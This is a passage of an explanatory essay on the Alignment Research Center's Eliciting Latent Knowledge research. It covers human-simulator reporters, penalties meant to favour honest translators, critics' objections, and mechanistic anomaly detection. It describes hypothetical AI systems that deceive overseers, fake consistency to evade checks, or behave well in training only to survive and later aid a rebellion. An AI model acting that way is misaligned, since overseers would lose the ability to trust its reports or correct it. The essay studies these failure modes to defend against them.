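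Christiano and colleagues were by far most worried about messy mismatches between human and AI world models, in which the AI's categories are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and people might not recognise them as categories at all. They pointed to large language models, whose internal workings include some structures researchers recognise and many they do not. They also considered simpler mismatches. People often picture an AI that thinks about atoms where humans think about solid objects, which Christiano and colleagues found useful for building examples but did not think very likely. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, predicting events from alien principles of sociology that never mention individuals.

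Like squaring in the earlier example, ontology identification is a special case, so solving it would not by itself solve ELK. A predictor might do more than inference in a Bayes net, such as training new models while it runs, and a method for matching two Bayes nets might fail on it. Christiano and colleagues called ontology identification the "base case" and expected later solutions to build on it. They had rough ideas for how to do that, but nothing comparable to the formula that turns squares into products.

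The rounds with the operator, the assistants and imitative generalisation therefore suggest that any full solution to ELK has to handle the mismatch, and that better labels will not be enough. These conclusions are more limited than the claim that "ELK reduces to ontology identification". They rest on argument, and a builder could weaken them by refuting the breaker's claim about the resources that explanations require.

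Easy questions can be enough when the two models are related simply. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight (2025)* considers a linear translation between them, in which each human concept is a weighted sum of quantities inside the AI. If a concept depends on two such quantities, two suitably different examples are enough to find both weights, which then give the right answer everywhere else. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the cases that people understand are varied enough. But the linear assumption excludes the situation Christiano and colleagues feared, in which the translation is complicated and becomes more so as the predictor grows.

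### Making the wrong reporter more expensive

Since labels could not separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues turned to how the reporters work inside. Training normally adjusts a reporter to reduce its errors. They proposed training it to reduce

errors + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty matters. If the labels are perfect, both reporters make no errors, and training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The builder needs a measurable property that always costs the human simulator more than it costs the direct translator.

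**Complexity.** For a large enough predictor, a human simulator is shorter than a translator. The simulator has to describe the whole human model, including how all its concepts affect one another, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator only has to record how each concept appears in the predictor, but that record gets longer as the predictor's model moves further from ours.

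Christiano and colleagues worked this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of living cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a group of five cells that moves diagonally. The translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question does not help, because even the pattern for a single object can be longer than all the rules. Christiano and colleagues admitted that examples from physics could not be scaled up forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they thought that other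 kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

A simulator could take more computation time than a translator, because it has to do inference in the human's model to answer even one question, while a translator might just look up the answer. The breaker again makes the predictor larger. If it has ten trillion nodes, looking up an answer could mean checking a great many of them. This time the builder can reply that the predictor has already done its own inference and the translator can reuse the results. The translator's advantage could grow as the predictor grows.

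It is an advantage, however, only if the simulator has to do hard inference in training. Some inference is practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator would probably fail at that too, so including an encrypted message in the training data would not separate them. The builder needs questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody would find a set of such questions, and wrote that this counterexample offered "much more hope" than the previous ones.

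**Dependence on late variables.** The predictor computes the video last, and a simulator needs the video to work out what people will believe. A translator can stop once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads, plus its own. In the earlier example of the fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the rip.

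The breaker now has the robber first tamper with the camera undetectably, then steal the diamond only if the tampering succeeds. Once it succeeds, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet worked out whether the robber takes it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter answers "safe" without working out whether the theft happens.

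The builder penalises reporters that work with many predictors, to discourage simulators. A simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents these in the same way. A translator is tailored to a particular predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless for a predictor with its nodes arranged differently.

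The breaker describes a simulator that has memorised its own predictor. Before answering, it makes a quick random check and gives a nonsensical answer if anything is different, so it works with only one predictor. Memorising a complicated predictor would make this reporter very long, and the complexity penalty would then count against it, but some huge predictors have short descriptions. A model of physics at the level of atoms could be one, since every atom obeys the same few laws. Such a predictor would also have to specify the starting state of the atoms, including those that make up people, and this could take a long description. Christiano and colleagues thought that their counterexample survived the objection but considered the question unsettled.

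**Inconsistency.** A human simulator picks each answer to look convincing on its own. The builder compares its answers across many situations and penalises suspicious patterns among them. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with its own camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. A certain innocent-looking pattern of memory access makes tampering far more likely. The predictor has learned this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% whenever the pattern occurs. People can notice the pattern but do not know what it means, so they still put the chance at 1%.

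When the pattern occurs, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. The simulator explains the videos in which it looks safe as a person would, attributing half to tampering and half to a successful defence. It therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time, so the simulator's answers suggest that tampering and successful defence somehow prevent each other. The translator reports no such connection. An overseer can look for this kind of false connection without understanding the memory trick.

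The breaker's reporter starts with the simulator's answers, finds the patterns that a human check would catch, and adjusts the answers to hide them. It needs information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting that seems to require running the enormous predictor many times. But the reporter could instead use a much smaller model, perhaps only twice the size of the human model, that is right where people are wrong. Christiano and colleagues described their argument against consistency checks as "very far from watertight" and thought some check might still give the translator a large advantage.

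### Later variants of the penalties

The prize article describes other versions of these ideas, which the Alignment Research Center tested against the same pair of reporters. One penalises abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. A robber makes a series of attempts to cover the camera with a picture of the vault, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the picture goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, the builder needs a measure of how similar two situations are. The obvious measure, the similarity of the predictor's internal states, fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely alter its state but greatly alter the world it describes, so the honest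 translator's answers would jump as well.

Another version lets the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the predictor for each question, in the hope that this part holds the facts and not the video. It fails if the predictor keeps a running list of claims about the world and stores each one wherever there is room, because nobody can then know in advance where the claim about the diamond will be. If the reporter can choose where to look, the strategy fails again in the case of the robber who tampers before deciding whether to steal.

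Some people proposed penalising a reporter if it was easy to alter to work with many predictors, to catch a simulator that had memorised its own predictor. The breaker scrambles the simulator's code so that altering it is as hard as building a new one. The scrambled simulator can still be shorter and faster than a translator.

A fourth proposal avoids the jump to a large, alien predictor by training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and updating the reporter at each stage. The first reporter would probably be honest because the first predictor is simple, and small updates might keep it honest. The Alignment Research Center noted that this resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The center's counterexample is a predictor that starts using a second, quite different way of predicting,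 at first with very little weight. An honest reporter would then have to learn a new translation for a small gain in accuracy, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new part.

### Which ideas looked most hopeful

Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computation, including the one on late variables, gave direct translation a real advantage, especially when combined with consistency checks. They hoped the penalties would at least force a bad reporter to contain a translator. For example, the reporter that stops early in the case of the patient robber still has to work out where the diamond is on many other occasions. If people could use imitative generalisation to obtain the translator and the shortcuts separately, they could keep the translator and throw away the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they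 could strengthen the penalties enough for this to work.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about an approach they could describe only vaguely. The translator and the simulator both give answers that fit ordinary expectations, for example that a dropped object falls, but for different reasons. The translator's answers fit because something in the predictor's model behaves the way falling objects do, while the simulator's fit because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. A training method that could trace these reasons might reward the translator for having the right one. Christiano and colleagues had no good account of what a reason is or how a training method would use one, and ARC's next approach grew out of these questions.

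### What the narrowing taught

Before this work, a researcher could reasonably hope that solving the technical problems with debate or amplification would be enough to make AI systems honest about what they know. Christiano and colleagues made generous assumptions about these methods and still found a case in which they failed. Their conclusion depends on the claim that explaining can take far more resources than predicting. Even so, it clarifies what people who work on these methods would need to show, which is either that AI assistants can teach people everything that matters with the resources available or that whatever takes too many resources to teach is harmless.

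The same difficulty affects interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. A researcher who seems to have found a neuron that is active whenever there is a diamond in the vault may have found one that is active whenever people will think there is a diamond. If a human concept corresponds to a single neuron, the researcher can probably tell which concept the neuron represents from its connections to other neurons. If the concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the whole network, the researcher needs a way to choose among many possible readings. Christiano and colleagues thought that any complete set of rules for choosing would amount to a plausible solution to ELK.

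Researchers could also use the two reporters to test new proposals quickly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training (2026)* still uses the distinction between them to explain its method, which trains a language model on feedback of varying quality and tells it how good the feedback is. The model is then asked to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its prize article and objected that the model might learn only what evaluators of each quality tend to say. It could then behave badly when asked about an evaluator better than any it had seen. This objection shows that the method lacks a worst-case guarantee, but leaves open how well it works on current models.

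Each penalty also adds a condition that a breaker's counterexample must meet. To defeat all five together, the breaker would probably need a predictor that is enormous but short to describe, training questions that human-style inference can handle with little computation, situations where people's beliefs are settled before the facts are, and an easy way to fake consistency. Nobody has shown how likely this combination is, which doesn't matter in the worst-case game but does matter to a developer choosing a method. Christiano and colleagues suggested that developers in this position train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will probably say what people would have believed anyway, so even a single alarm deserves attention. They warned that this reasoning fails if developers train reporters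 to disagree with one another or to raise alarms.

Their view of the narrower problem had also changed. At first they thought the main difficulty was finding any penalty that would favour the translator over the simulator. After working through the proposals, they believed several techniques could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was any fundamental difficulty beyond a long list of technical ones. They had not found a method that survived every counterexample, or a single clean case that defeated every method. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

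## The charge that the hard part was left out

ARC gave reasons each time it narrowed the problem, but both times it kept the part it could describe. Some critics think the hard part of alignment is in what ARC left out. Others object to ARC's preference for problems that can be stated concretely, and a few suspect that the narrower problem is as hard as the broad one.

### What ontology identification leaves over

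Critics who think the difficulty lies in what a reduction leaves unsolved can cite ARC's own report. Christiano and colleagues tentatively thought that ELK had two key difficulties, ontology identification and learned optimisation, which is search or goal-directed reasoning that arises inside a trained model. They could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK, mainly because they had very little idea how hard learned optimisation would be. Learned optimisation might be straightforward once somebody had solved ontology identification, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

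The SmartVault's predictor might work out which objects are in the room and then train a small model to forecast how they will interact. The small model may learn things that appear nowhere in the predictor's main Bayes net, and to report them, the reporter has to find a new translation for each situation. It could do this by applying a good solution to ELK to the small model, but it could also use plain gradient descent to find an inner reporter that answers as a human would. Both approaches score perfectly in training, so the human simulator problem recurs one level down. ARC's researchers would choose ELK because they want honest answers, but minimising training loss gives the predictor no reason to do the same.

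A predictor might also use a model of the world to choose its own next steps of thought, like a person deciding what to write on scratch paper. Knowledge can then build up both in the model that chooses the steps and in whatever procedure the steps carry out. Solving ELK for the whole predictor means solving it for these two smaller systems, and Christiano and colleagues expected a realistic AI to contain many such systems without clear boundaries between them.

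They had some rough hopes. Imitative generalisation might find the small model and show it to people, who could apply ELK to it directly. Training might require the reporter to support each answer with the kind of evidence a good ELK method provides, such as evidence that the answer comes from the fastest function that does well on the training questions. Or a solution to ontology identification might carry over to the inner models unchanged, though this did not seem very likely for any of the penalties they had considered. If they were given a powerful AI tomorrow, they expected their methods would almost certainly fail on large enough models that do learned optimisation. They thought it plausible that their techniques were already close to solving ontology identification and that most of the remaining difficulty was learned optimisation. In that case the 5% figure would be closer to the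 truth.

Their defence is that ontology identification is the base case. Researchers can work on it without thinking about inner models, but working on inner models seems very difficult without knowing what a good reporter should do with a simple predictor. Christiano also came to the problem from the more ominous case, in which gradient descent produces a capable AI with goals of its own, rather than choosing it for convenience. That case led him to look for ways to learn what such an AI knows without building it. The obvious obstacle was that people might obtain its knowledge but be unable to use it, because they could not match its concepts to their own.

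This is a good reason to do ontology identification first, but it doesn't show that much of the difficulty lies there. Christiano and colleagues described the two difficulties as "genres of counterexamples" with no precise boundary between them. They were fairly sceptical of research that assumes one is solved to work on the other, since key difficulties could fall between the two. Their own programme postpones learned optimisation without assuming it is solved, which is safer but carries some of the same risk.

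The figures and the inner models are specific to ELK. Every special case leaves out part of the general problem, but a large omission in ELK is no evidence of how much other special cases leave out.

### Abilities that gradient descent did not produce

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a broader version of the objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", when their abilities suddenly start to work across a very wide range of new situations but whatever had kept the systems aligned does not.

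Soares discussed ELK in a dialogue with an imaginary researcher who hopes that gradient descent can decode any intelligence it can create. He objected to this position, but warned that his imaginary researchers might hold cruder views than the real ones.

An AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. People accumulated most of their knowledge of technology through culture, while their genes hardly changed. If an AI's abilities grow similarly, developers may not be able to correct its bad behaviour simply by adjusting its weights.

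The reporter might also lose track of the AI's concepts. Soares imagined scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution, decode the visual cortex, and keep up fairly well as far as the primates. Then the animals invent an internal language and abstract mathematics, and tools built to decode vision are not much help with thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then have to keep it honest through the same transition.

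He thinks the plan avoids the problem by assuming that abilities will come from "the slow grind of gradient descent". He made similar complaints about proposals for truthful AI and for dividing AI into separate limited services. His objection therefore applies to almost any reduction that assumes an AI's abilities come mainly from gradient descent.

Christiano replied that he often thought about other sources of ability, and gave four examples:

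- **Internal search.** An AI might search for hypotheses that fit its data or for policies that work well. Christiano thought aligning this search was much like aligning gradient descent, except that the outer training also has to make the AI align the search. He tentatively believed that if ARC's approaches to ontology identification worked at all, they would at least provide the incentive.
- **Internal natural selection.** Patterns of activity that gain influence might come to dominate an AI's behaviour without any plan behind them. He thought this could be trickier, because the AI has less control over the process. One remedy might be for the AI to run deliberate searches that are more powerful than the accidental selection. ARC gave this low priority because it was so remote from existing systems.
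- **Choosing how to think.** An AI might pick its own mental steps according to the results it expects from them. Here Christiano's hope was that an AI that was aligned so far would try to think in ways that kept it aligned.
- **New algorithms.** An AI might adopt new methods that brought alignment problems of their own. It could want to stay aligned and still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish might build an AI that wants paperclips. He proposed treating such an AI like future generations of humans, by leaving it well placed to solve the problem.

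He thought some of these were real problems, but none looked fatal. But several of his answers assume that alignment has succeeded up to that point, and the reply about internal search depends partly on a solution to ontology identification that nobody has. He also said it was hard to judge whether training would find an aligned search as easily as an unaligned one until the alignment method was clearer. So ARC had thought about the remainder, but the list does not show that the remainder is small.

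Christiano found the objection about concepts too vague to use. ARC usually thinks about one step of gradient descent at a time and, given a good reporter before the step, tries to find a good one after it. He asked his critics to describe a particular computation an AI might be running, explain why it would keep tracking reality in unfamiliar situations, and show why the reporter would not. When he tried this himself, he found no case that looked fatal.

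He also anticipated the reply that critics can describe only cases people understand, while the danger comes from reasoning that people do not understand. He said researchers can test for this by taking a fact about reasoning that people might easily not have discovered, imagining that nobody had, and asking whether the method would still work.

One reader described how a language model could become much more capable without a single training step and outpace a reporter whose weights are fixed. The model's own weights never change, but it has somewhere to store text and a simple system that gives it goals. It writes down hypotheses, tests them, records the results and learns to write better prompts for itself. The reader compared it to an immortal scientist with a poor memory who is trapped in an escape room and keeps notes, perhaps in code, about the puzzles and about how to solve puzzles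 in general.

This is close to the scratch-paper case in ARC's 2021 report, where the reporter has to extract knowledge from the notes as well as from the network. Once somebody describes the mechanism, Soares's worry becomes a version of ELK for learned optimisation, a problem ARC had named but not solved. The remaining disagreement is over whether there are other mechanisms that nobody can yet describe.

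### Working only on what people can describe

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to ARC's way of choosing problems. Christiano had advised people to work on the hardest difficulties they could describe concretely, and not to become too pessimistic about an approach until they could see fairly precisely where it was stuck. Wentworth replied that this assumes finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not the hard part. If it is, he argued, anyone who follows the advice is bound to fail. Work on the parts that are already clear might help clarify the others, but he expected this to be extremely slow and perhaps never to succeed.

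Wentworth recommended looking at the ways many strategies fail, noticing failures that seem alike, and trying to state exactly what they have in common. He said researchers could mostly ignore strategies that do not address the common difficulty, even before they could state it. He compared disregarding such hunches until someone formalises them to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial has finished.

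Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formalised. He counts it as concrete if researchers can give examples of it, explain how it defeats particular approaches, and say at which step of a plan it will appear. They should also be willing to change their minds if it doesn't appear there. He said ARC looked for patterns in failures much as Wentworth recommended. But he did not think anyone had found the sharp left turn this way, because the strategies proposed so far fail for more basic reasons, and nobody has a collection of otherwise sound strategies that all failed at the left turn.

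Christiano considered what else Wentworth might mean. If ARC's examples are symptoms of one deep problem, he thought, studying them is a sensible way to learn about it, just as a deeply confused physicist might study the simplest phenomenon that shows the confusion. But he agreed that his method would be in trouble if a bigger difficulty came at a later step of the plan and there was a good argument for it that yielded no concrete story. He had not found any such argument persuasive, and said he was keen to hear one.

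Wentworth also thought that ARC's method would produce strategies that ignore unknown dangers, the opposite of how security experts think. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer not to bother with attackers who secretly relay messages between two people, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought good security experts spend most of their time on particular threats. Another reader pointed out that security can also fail because of an assumption shared by the whole system, and gave the example of an opponent with a quantum computer. Defences against familiar attacks don't help if they all assume that the opponent has an ordinary computer.

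Both men could find support in ARC's 2021 report. Working through particular counterexamples changed the researchers' minds about where the difficulty lay, as Christiano would expect. But their account of the direct translator had a large gap. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say precisely what its functions should do, or even why anyone should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition was that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. A translation should therefore go from the predictor's model to reality and then to the human's model, but nobody has turned this idea into a definition.

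They avoided the gap by using only cases where the right translation is obvious, such as the Game of Life. If a method worked in all of those, they planned to look for cases where it was unclear what the reporter ought to say. Their favourite idea, tracing the reasons for a reporter's answers, ran into the same trouble sooner. They expected to meet many of the philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years, but hoped these would be easier with two particular reporters to tell apart. This is a reasonable bet, but Wentworth is right that they still had to state the problem.

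His objection applies to every reduction that the builder-breaker game produces. A breaker can win only with a case that somebody can describe, so the game will never reveal a difficulty that nobody can describe.

### Whether the narrow problem is any easier

Some alignment researchers argued in response to ARC's report that ontology identification could not stay narrow. They imagined an automatic method that starts with a predictor and people's correct answers to easy cases, and produces a reporter that answers yes or no. They made two demands:

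- **Safety.** Whenever the reporter says yes, the true answer is yes. It may say no by mistake.
- **Generalisation.** The reporter says yes to at least one case outside the easy ones.

Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault, and the easy cases are plans that use only one actuator. The method produces a reporter that also answers yes for, say, one plan with two actuators. Since the reporter is never wrong when it answers yes, the researchers can add this plan to the easy cases and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. The new reporter must then answer yes for at least one more plan. If the researchers can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, they can repeat this until the reporter answers every case correctly.

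They found this hard to believe, because concepts eventually stop giving clear answers. One of them had been at a paragliding event that sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed, until a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. There was more than one sensible way to classify this pilot, so people chose one that suited their purposes. A method that extends the concept "diamond" to every possible situation has to make similar choices, which requires knowing what people care about. A method that stops extending a concept before it becomes unclear needs the same knowledge to decide where to stop. But the training data contained only factual answers, so they did not see where a method would get this knowledge.

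In one of their examples, a robot surgeon rebuilds a pet dog as its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog cannot digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A reporter that has learned to ignore changes of position and orientation has no obvious basis for treating reflection as harmless to a diamond but fatal to a dog.

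If the argument is right, the narrow problem still contains the complexity of human values, which Christiano and colleagues thought they had set aside. The argument would also count directly against ARC's aim, which is for training to produce an honest reporter without people having to understand the predictor first. People could still work out a model's concepts piece by piece, as the researchers pointed out, but this might be too slow to be competitive.

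The researchers did not claim to have proved it, and readers found several weak points. One is the step from a little generalisation to unlimited generalisation. Suppose a reporter can judge whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, an example the researchers also used, but only if the essay has fewer than 100,000 characters. Suppose also that the only way to improve the reporter is to have it delete one blank space from the end of an essay and try again. Each round lets it judge a few slightly longer essays, which meets the demand for generalisation. However many rounds there are, it never learns to judge a long essay that ends in a full stop.

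The result also depends heavily on the demand for perfect safety. A reporter that was wrong about one yes in a thousand would make roughly 500 mistakes over half a million rounds, and every mistake would go into the data for the next round. The researchers agreed that their guarantee was probably too strong, but suspected that weaker ones would lead to the same result.

Another reader objected that a reporter need not rule on every case. If a plan takes the diamond apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the AI can choose a plan that plainly keeps the diamond safe. This is close to ARC's position, because narrow elicitation leaves out borderline cases. The researchers answered that recognising a borderline case also takes some knowledge of people's values, as the mirror-image dog shows. Developers could reject every strange plan, but would then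 fall behind less careful competitors.

The dog is a weaker example than it looks, though. It starves within days, so an overseer can ask plainly whether it will be alive next month. The AI can answer without knowing what "healthy" means to people, but someone has to think of asking. That moves some of the difficulty from the reporter to the choice of questions, and an honest reporter would not solve that part. The argument gives a reason to doubt any guarantee that covers all possible situations. It has less bearing on a reporter that answers plain questions and often declines to answer the rest, and it does not apply to reductions that don't involve extending human concepts.

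The reader of Demski's essay who doubted that anyone had split alignment into two separate parts also suspected that something about alignment resists division of labor. In the rest of the economy, people get a lot done by dividing work so that each person can almost forget about the other parts. Demski's explanation is that alignment researchers are still confused about the key concepts. They cannot state a subproblem exactly enough to guarantee that its solution will fit the plan, so they have to keep the whole plan in mind while solving it.

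In ELK, two solutions to ontology identification might work equally well on a simple predictor, while only one carries over to the models that a predictor trains inside itself. Christiano and colleagues thought a good approach was one that would carry over, but they chose to look for any solution first and check this afterwards, because they understood the simple case much better. Someone could therefore solve the simple case and then have to start again.

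A one-way split may still be enough to make progress, because people only need to be able to work on the base case first. A reduction in the strict sense doesn't need separable parts. Someone who knows the formula for computing products from squares can study squaring alone. The separability objection therefore applies most strongly to decompositions and to special cases that nobody yet knows how to extend.

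### An old problem under a new name

ARC did not discover ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues said that many researchers had identified similar problems over the previous ten years, and that readers who thought ELK important should give significant credit to the people at MIRI who had long been interested in it. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they chose a new term that would mean more to people in machine learning. They also preferred ELK because the boundary between ontology identification and learned optimisation was unclear.

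One of the closest precedents is an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, on the website Arbital. According to Christiano and colleagues, it discusses essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. Yudkowsky thought that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict a user's labels would always involve a model of the user. He focused on errors in the labels and on the chance that the AI would reuse a model of people it already had.

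Christiano had earlier worried that a reporter might reuse the predictor's model of people. In ARC's report, he and his colleagues set that worry aside and concentrated on perfect labels, because a reporter that could not reuse the predictor's model might still build its own. They called the change of focus a small step forward and said the underlying problem was the same.

They also explicitly set aside the half of the older problem that deals with borderline cases and unfamiliar states of the world. The argument about extending concepts forever and the mirror-image dog are both mostly about that half.

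Christiano and colleagues said that their main contributions were a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches and why it seems hard. Their treatment of an older proposal is a fair test of this claim. The first write-up of the problem that they knew of had suggested bisimulation, which means matching the states of two world models so that the models behave in step. Suppose thieves have taken the diamond and tampered with the sensors so that everything looks to people as if the diamond were safe. Events in the human model then unfold as they would with a safe diamond, so the best match pairs the theft with the safe state, which is the same answer the human simulator gives.

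The write-up had not claimed that its proposal worked in the worst case, so the flaw did not discredit it. The SmartVault gave researchers a quick way to find that flaw, which merely renaming the problem would not have done.

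## From matching world models to detecting unusual mechanisms

ARC did not solve ontology identification or show that it was unsolvable. In November 2022, almost a year after the ELK report, Christiano published a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, about joint work with his ARC colleague Mark Xu. ARC was now asking whether a model had reached a particular prediction in its usual way, rather than which parts of the model correspond to human concepts such as "diamond".

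The new question grew out of ARC's favourite idea from 2021, which was to trace the reasons behind a reporter's answers. Within a year ARC was working on almost nothing else. In the comments under his post, Christiano described the earlier proposals as simple options that did not require solving philosophical problems or building complicated new machinery. He wrote that ARC had now "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

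### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

Suppose the vault's owner collects many cases in which the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on camera and the diamond is actually safe. In these predictions, millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, which is consistent across several camera angles and stays the same from frame to frame. A mechanistic explanation is an account of how the network's weights and inputs produce this very specific pattern. If the network simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

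When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, the owner checks whether the same explanation accounts for this prediction, and rejects the plan if it doesn't. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they seem innocuous.

In one of Christiano's examples, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way, so the explanation about a stable arrangement of atoms no longer applies. It also no longer applies if the robber feeds the cameras a picture, because the cameras no longer pick up light from the diamond. Even a replica that matched the original atom for atom would count as an anomaly. Atoms normally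 stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the robber caused an enormous disturbance and designed it to leave everything as it was. Christiano thought it plausible to define any action that leaves the normal explanation intact as not stealing the diamond.

This method doesn't require finding "diamond" inside the model. It also doesn't train a reporter to answer questions, so training cannot produce a human simulator by mistake. The explanation can be far too long for a person to read, provided a computer can check whether it applies. However, the method needs a set of examples with almost no tampering, an exact definition of an explanation and a computationally feasible way to find one. Tampering must also always work through a different mechanism from the normal one, and a computer must be able to tell the two apart.

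Ramana Kumar, commenting on the post, doubted that the old problem had gone away. He thought the explanation might rest on some alien concept inside the model that behaves like a lasting object in all the training examples, but that people would reject if they understood it. If that concept also covered some kinds of theft, the usual explanation would still apply when the diamond was gone. Christiano was willing to assume that the model was as strange as possible, but he could not construct such a case and tentatively thought it impossible. He asked what would physically be happening in the vault, and what kind of circuit could account for both the ordinary case and the theft.

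Kumar also suggested tentatively that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and he thought these conditions contradicted each other. Christiano answered that researchers could look for a model that plans elaborate tampering which no explanation distinguishes from normal behaviour, without settling what "know" means. He compared the situation to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge until the first is done. So researchers could eventually falsify the approach, but they could not yet run the decisive test.

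If the method works, it should also apply beyond ELK. Christiano imagined a model whose goal is to make paperclips and which predicts videos accurately during training only to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. These come from a different mechanism, so a detector might flag them, and the developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on that case. He noted that this would not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

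### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC worked through the method in the Game of Life, where the right answers are easy to see. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. In the example, scientists do not know the rules and see only two sensors, A and B, each of which reports whether one cell is alive. The sensors are 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B.

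Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on about 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object is travelling between the sensors and call it a glider, but they don't know what it consists of.

They train a model to produce realistic sensor readings. Suppose it does so by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, running the game for 1,000 steps and reporting what the two sensors would show. The method then has three steps:

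1. Start with the crudest estimate, which treats every cell as independent of the others. It implies that the sensors are unrelated, so it does not explain the extra A-B patterns.
2. Add that the random filling sometimes creates the five cells of a glider in the right place, and that sometimes nothing blocks its path. The estimate rises to about 0.004%. This is less than half the true rate but about forty times the rate for unrelated sensors.
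3. When an A-B pattern appears in a new run, check whether a glider really formed there and had a clear path. If so, a glider caused the pattern. If not, the cause was coincidence or something else.

In this example, the scientists could read the explanation and learn what a glider is. ARC wanted a procedure that would work even if nobody read the explanation, because people couldn't expect to understand an explanation of a network with trillions of parameters.

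Besides gliders, other patterns, such as one called an acorn, may set off both sensors, and the sensors may also fire 100 steps apart by luck. Luck is easy to exclude because it adds nothing to the correlation between the sensors. ARC deals with acorns by setting a threshold. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the other 0.01%, and the scientists accept any explanation that accounts for at least 99.9%. An acceptable explanation can then leave out acorns but not gliders. The method flags a new A-B pattern if any acceptable explanation fails to cover it, so it flags patterns caused by acorns but not those caused by gliders.

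In the vault, the owner would choose a small ε, larger than the chance of tampering in the training examples, and accept any explanation that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the safe-looking diamonds. Christiano relied on this step in his reply to Kumar. An explanation that covers both the normal cases and a theft does no harm if another accepted explanation covers only the normal cases.

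The threshold causes some false alarms. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and a billion mechanisms each account for an equal share of the safe diamonds. The method can then leave out any one mechanism and flag a diamond that is safe because of it. Christiano considered such errors mild. To reduce them, the owner could use cleaner training examples, or have the AI choose a mix of plans that resembles the normal mix of mechanisms.

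### New ways of succeeding

A more serious kind of false alarm occurs when a good outcome happens in a new way. A glider gun is a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. Each one causes an A-B pattern, and the scientists would want to count it as a glider. But the explanation includes the claim that gliders form by chance when the grid is first filled, and the gun's gliders formed differently. The method flags all of them because it detects anomalies, including gliders that formed in an unusual way.

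The same could happen in a vault where nobody attempted a robbery during training. A clever defence against a robber would then be as unusual as tampering with the camera, and the method might flag both. One commenter pointed out that people will often want an AI to do something new, such as curing a cancer for the first time, so no earlier case can show the normal reason for success. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for a new one.

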